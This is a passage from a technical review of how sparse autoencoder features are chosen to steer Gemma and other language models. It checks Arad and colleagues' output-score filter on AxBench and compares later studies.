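Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts survive each threshold on AxBench. In their first experiment, a threshold of 0.01 removed 60%, but that figure covers all layers. The share removed may well be smaller at layers 20 and 31, where output scores are higher. The published averages do limit how many concepts could have survived. At layer 20, 500 concepts with an average score of 0.293 have a combined score of 146.5. No concept can score below zero, so the concepts that pass the strictest filter can't total more than 146.5. Their average is 0.546, so there can be at most about 268 of them, which means the filter removed at least 46%. At layer 31, the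 same calculation gives at most about 411 survivors, or at least 18% removed.

The true number of survivors could be much lower. Suppose 200 of the 500 concepts (40%) survived at layer 20. Those 200 would contribute 109.2 points, leaving 37.3 for the other 300, an average of 0.12. If a concept without a usable feature scores zero as a failure, the filtered method's average over all 500 concepts is 109.2 ÷ 500, or 0.218, which is lower than the average without any filter.

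Counting every dropped concept as zero is harsh, since a user could still steer with the rejected feature. But if the rejected features are used, the average over all concepts returns to exactly 0.293, however many pass the filter, because filtering doesn't change how well any feature steers. The re-run therefore shows no improvement from filtering over the full set of concepts. The average rises to 0.546 because it includes only the concepts whose features passed.

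This is still useful, because users can treat a low output score as a sign that a feature is unlikely to work, and can then write a prompt or train a ReFT-r1 direction instead. At layer 20, the filter identified a group of concepts for which SAE steering did nearly twice as well as usual, which is good evidence that the output score predicts something beyond the feature's own token list.

The re-run is weaker evidence about how SAEs compare with other methods. The surviving concepts may be easier for every method, perhaps because many correspond to particular words. A fair comparison would average the scores of ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting over the same concepts. The re-run also tests only whether researchers can recognise the wrong features. To test whether SAEs steer well "if you select the right features", as the paper's title has it, researchers could collect several candidate features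 for each of the 500 concepts and steer with the one that has the highest output score.

### Checking the headline claims

Arad and colleagues write that at layer 20 their filtered SAE features reach 90.7% of the performance of the best method. The preceding claim is about representation-based methods, which steer by changing internal activations, so "the best method" should mean the best of those. But 90.7% is the ratio to LoRA (0.546 ÷ 0.602), which changes the model's weights. The ratio to ReFT-r1, which does change activations, is 86.7%. LoReFT also changes activations and scored higher than ReFT-r1. If it belongs in the group, the ratio falls to 70.3%, and the claim that SAEs lead the group at layer 31 is also wrong. The filtered SAE features reach 51% of the performance of prompting, the best method overall, at layer 20 and 44% at layer 31.

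The wording of the main claim also varies. In the preprint's abstract, filtering makes SAEs "competitive with supervised methods". In the abstract on the conference's proceedings page, the result is described as "matching the performance of existing supervised methods". Taken at face value, the published scores make "competitive" defensible. The filtered SAE beats DiffMean, which needs labelled texts, at both layers and ReFT-r1 at one. "Matching" is too strong for LoRA, which scores 10% higher at layer 20 and 23% higher at layer 31, and plainly wrong for LoReFT. Neither word reflects the missing concepts or the change of set-up.

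Wu and colleagues now list the same scores on AxBench's public leaderboard as "SAE (filtered)", with an average of 0.508, just below ReFT-r1 at 0.543. ReFT-r1's average includes the two layers of the 2B model, which Arad and colleagues did not test. On layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model alone, ReFT-r1 averages 0.516, almost level with the filtered SAE. The leaderboard has no note that the filtered average leaves out concepts.

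## Tests by other researchers, 2025 and 2026

Other researchers soon tried the output score on their own SAEs and concepts, usually alongside an alternative they were proposing. They disagree about how much the score helps.

### Ninety SAEs and a rival score

Xu Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, posted in October 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They had an LLM label 100 features from each SAE, then measured how well each feature steered the model towards its label.

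Their scoring stays close to AxBench where Arad and colleagues' re-run departed from it. They take instructions from Alpaca-Eval, use gpt-4o-mini as the judge, and compute the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging. Any gain from filtering in their tests therefore can't come from the changes Arad and colleagues made.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
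| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score raised the average by 75%, 71% and 80%. The 80% gain was at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where Arad and colleagues had gained 86% by filtering. The SAEs and concepts were different from theirs, so this is good independent evidence that the output score can pick out features that steer better than average. As in the re-run, the average leaves out concepts whose features were rejected.

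The bottom row of the table is Wang and colleagues' own method. Token confidence measures how sharply the model's prediction concentrates on its *k* most likely next tokens:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

A lower value means a more confident model. The selection score is the change when the feature is amplified:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}})$$

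With *k* = 1, Wang and colleagues' default, only the most likely token counts. If the top token has a probability of 0.2 before steering and 0.8 after it, the change is −ln 0.8 + ln 0.2, or −1.39, whether or not it is the same token both times. Their test uses a steering factor of 10 and the prompt "From my experience,", and is almost the same as the one behind the output score.

Token confidence doesn't use the logit lens, so it can find a feature whose effect the list of 20 promoted tokens fails to predict. But it can't distinguish a useful effect from a useless one. A feature that makes the model certain to write "the" gets an extreme score, and so does one that spreads the model's probability across thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues look at both ends of the ranking and keep whichever end steers better.

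Wang and colleagues report that token confidence improves on the output score by 52.52% on average, but the averages in their table imply relative gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, with a mean of 30%. The ICLR version doesn't explain the difference. It gives the gains over no selection as 146.28%, 132.89% and 103.73% for token confidence, and 74.87%, 70.43% and 80.03% for the output score. The gaps between these figures average 52.52 percentage points, so the reported improvement is a percentage of the score without selection, not of the output score.

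Even 30% may be too high, because of how Wang and colleagues chose the features. For each SAE, they formed several subsets from the two ends of the ranking, ranging from a single feature to the top 20%, tested how well each subset steered, and kept the best. They don't describe retesting that subset on new answers. Keeping the best subset raises the score even if the ranking is worthless. Suppose one feature in ten has a steering score of 1.4 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.14. If the ranking is random, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two features at the extreme ends scores 1.4. Keeping the better of those two would give an average of 0.19 × 1.4, or about 0.27, almost double the true average. Real scores are probably less extreme, which would make the effect smaller. The output score's subsets were the same size, but Wang and colleagues describe this search only for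 token confidence.

They also chose *k* = 1 because it performed best. With *k* = 10 on Gemma-2-2B the score is 0.245, and with *k* = 5 on Qwen it is 0.302, both barely above the output score's results. Token confidence beats the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. In one that it loses, the "gated" design on Gemma-2-9B, it scores 0.143 against the output score's 0.389. Token confidence may well be the better measure, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

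### Interpretability as a guide to steering

The question in the paper's title is directly relevant to Arad and colleagues' distinction between inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by giving an LLM a feature's label and asking it to predict which of 14 passages would activate the feature. This tests how well the label describes the feature's inputs.

They then compared the 90 SAEs in pairs using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so the two measures ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order. After selection by token confidence, tau fell to 0.082, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the first version of the paper, the comparison after selection used each SAE's gain in steering instead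 of its final score, and the correlation was also close to zero.

Within each SAE, steering with only the most interpretable tenth of the features lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen. This supports Arad and colleagues' argument that a good description of a feature's inputs is a poor reason to steer with it.

Some of the mismatch may come from vague labels, though, which could lower interpretability scores and raise steering scores. One published example is a feature that steers very well (1.32) but has a mediocre interpretability score (0.57). Its label is "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Almost any paragraph contains such words, so the judge might have given even an unsteered answer a high concept rating. A label this broad is also nearly useless for predicting which passages activate the feature.

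### No gain on AxBench's smaller model

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the output score on Gemma-2-2B, using AxBench's own code at layer 20 with all 500 concepts. They compared it with a filter based on their LLM agent, which describes a feature's inputs and outputs separately. In this filter, an LLM judges from those descriptions whether the feature is likely to steer well. They applied both filters to the same steered answers and ratings, so the only difference was which concepts each filter kept.

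Liu and colleagues plotted the average steering score against coverage, the share of concepts kept, and compared the areas under the curves. A filter can't do well on this measure just by discarding nearly every concept. The area for the agent's filter was 30.5% larger than for the output score and 23.2% larger than for the unfiltered baseline. These figures imply that the output score's area was about 6% smaller than the baseline's (1.232 / 1.305 ≈ 0.944).

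They suggest that on the smaller model, a high output score is a less reliable sign that the steered text will stay fluent and on topic. A feature can easily pass a test on one next token and still ruin a full answer. In their runs, the average score fell once the steering factor passed 2, and repetition dominated the answers from a factor of 3.

The agent's filter also takes into account the concept the user wants, which the output score does not. The output score could therefore pass the feature that promotes "war" even if the label mentioned only business. An LLM given information about what the feature promotes can spot this mismatch. However, the agent requires far more computation than the output score, using about 760,000 LLM tokens per feature.

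Liu and colleagues also tested Arad and colleagues' rule for choosing steering factors. On the same set of answers, it gave an average of 0.105, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's rule. Arad and colleagues' rule is therefore unlikely to have raised the unfiltered scores in the re-run, and the judge, the instructions and the order of averaging are more likely causes. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the 9B model, and they describe their null result as consistent with the positive result on that model.

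### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) used different labels, the tags (such as "baseball") that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports. They then looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that could predict the tags.

For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting a tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored each match with a version of F1, a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms:

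$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

*TP* is the number of correct predictions, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed posts. The share of posts with the tag is π, and Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This weighting favours high thresholds, and therefore features that stay active through much of a post about the topic.

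They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered by clamping each feature and tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. In one case, with an "alcohol" feature clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, an answer the judge scored 1.5.

On several forums, the average score was about level with AxBench's published score for LoRA, though prompting still did better. The method also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had excluded from all their tuning, but they did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

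The comparison with LoRA uses different concepts for each method. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts, many of them long and obscure, while the SAE features were tested on topics such as dinosaurs or Formula 1. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen answer part of this objection by looking at the concept rating alone. Steering scored well below prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia's labels, but most of the gap closed with the new ones. Easier concepts would help both steering and prompting, so they don't readily explain the smaller gap.

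Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. But Wu and colleagues' paper describes choosing a factor for each concept. The difference is in the amount of data used to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen's choice should be less noisy because they used 15 answers per factor, with cross-validation, while AxBench used five.

When they removed the output score from the pipeline, performance fell only modestly, so the new labels may explain much of the improvement. The choice of features also helped. When they gave the chosen features back their original Neuronpedia labels, those features still steered better than random ones, even when the pipeline had not used the output score.

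The modest effect Jørgensen and Hansen found for the output score is closer to Arad and colleagues' results than it seems. At the same threshold of 0.001, Arad and colleagues' filter raised the AxBench average by only 27% at layer 20 and 7% at layer 31. Their larger gain at layer 20 required a threshold of 0.1, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not use.

### Selection without the output score

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) run a model on a set of questions, record which features are active on the tokens it generates, and pick the features whose activity correlates best with correct answers. They set each feature's steering strength to its average activation on successful answers.

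On Gemma-2-2B, steering with one feature chosen this way raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 52.2% to 53.0%, and left the refusal rate on harmful requests at 46.6%. Steering with one feature from every layer raised accuracy to 55.5% and the refusal rate to 73.8%. This suggests that Arad and colleagues' one-feature set-up may understate what SAEs can do, at least for broad behaviours such as refusal. However, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 54% to 40%, with very large variation between runs. In a separate run reported on the *CorrSteer* project page, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.4% to 21.9%.

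The same page describes a control in which steering with random features reduced MMLU accuracy to 6.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving valid answers. This is a weak control, because beating features that break the model doesn't show that correlation finds particularly good ones. The comparison with other selection methods is more useful, and the margin there is small. A method based on mutual information reached 55.0% on MMLU. Cho and colleagues did not include the output score in the comparison.

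Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, questioned the practice of choosing the top-ranked features, whatever the ranking method. Xu Wang and Difan Zou had also worked on the token confidence paper. The three researchers tested four methods that rank features by how their activations differ between wanted and unwanted text. They kept the top 50 features, drew another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 51st to 150th, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets of 100 steered better than the top 100. With 32 draws, a few would probably do so by luck, but the result does suggest that ranks in that range carry little information.

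To fix this, they add features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, since an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features. The improvements range from almost nothing to about 4.5 percentage points. They didn't test the output score, but it too rates each feature separately, so it could miss useful combinations.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used a check modelled on the output score to discard features with little effect, then measured how strongly they had to amplify each remaining feature to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They did not test the discarded features, so their results can't show whether the check helped. The features that passed still varied in the strength they needed. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, those that worked needed strengths between 2 and 10, and 12 of the 100 never reached the target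 even at 20. The same cut-off kept 113 of 300 candidates in Qwen3-8B and all 300 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a cut-off that is useful for one model may filter out nothing in another.

Part of that variation could be predicted from the SAE's weights alone. Features whose directions were close to those of many other features generally needed less amplification. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and weaker elsewhere. Khan and colleagues suggest that amplifying such a feature also strengthens neighbouring features, which may promote the same behaviour.

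### Where the results conflict

| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect of the output score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Selection method, across 90 SAEs | Gains of 71% to 80% |
| Liu and colleagues | Selection method only, on fixed answers | No gain |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Labels, selection and steering procedure | Modest gain |
| Khan and colleagues | Steering strength, after an output check | Not measured |
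| Cho and colleagues | Selection method and number of features | Not tested |
| Liu, Wang and Zou | Combination of features | Not tested |

The results conflict most on Gemma-2-2B, where Wang and colleagues found a gain of 75% and Liu and colleagues found none. Both used gpt-4o-mini as the judge, Alpaca-Eval instructions and AxBench's rule for choosing factors. They used different SAEs and concepts, but the most likely explanation may be the number of features they kept. Wang and colleagues averaged over small subsets of features with extreme scores, while Liu and colleagues measured an area across all levels of coverage. If only the few features with the highest output scores steer well, the small subsets would show a large gain and the area would barely change. The re-run showed a similar pattern at layer 20 of the 9B model.

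The results also conflict on whether features that detect a concept are good for steering towards it. In AxBench, choosing the best detector did not improve steering, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, choosing the most interpretable features usually made it worse. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose features mainly by how well they detected a tag, and these features steered well, a result the researchers call surprising.

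One possible reason is how they measured detection. AxBench used a feature's highest activation in a text, so a feature that fires on a single telltale word can score highly. Jørgensen and Hansen used the share of tokens on which a feature is active, which favours features that follow a topic through a whole post. They also kept only the 50 best matches from an SAE with about 131,000 features, whereas AxBench had to find a feature for every concept on its list.
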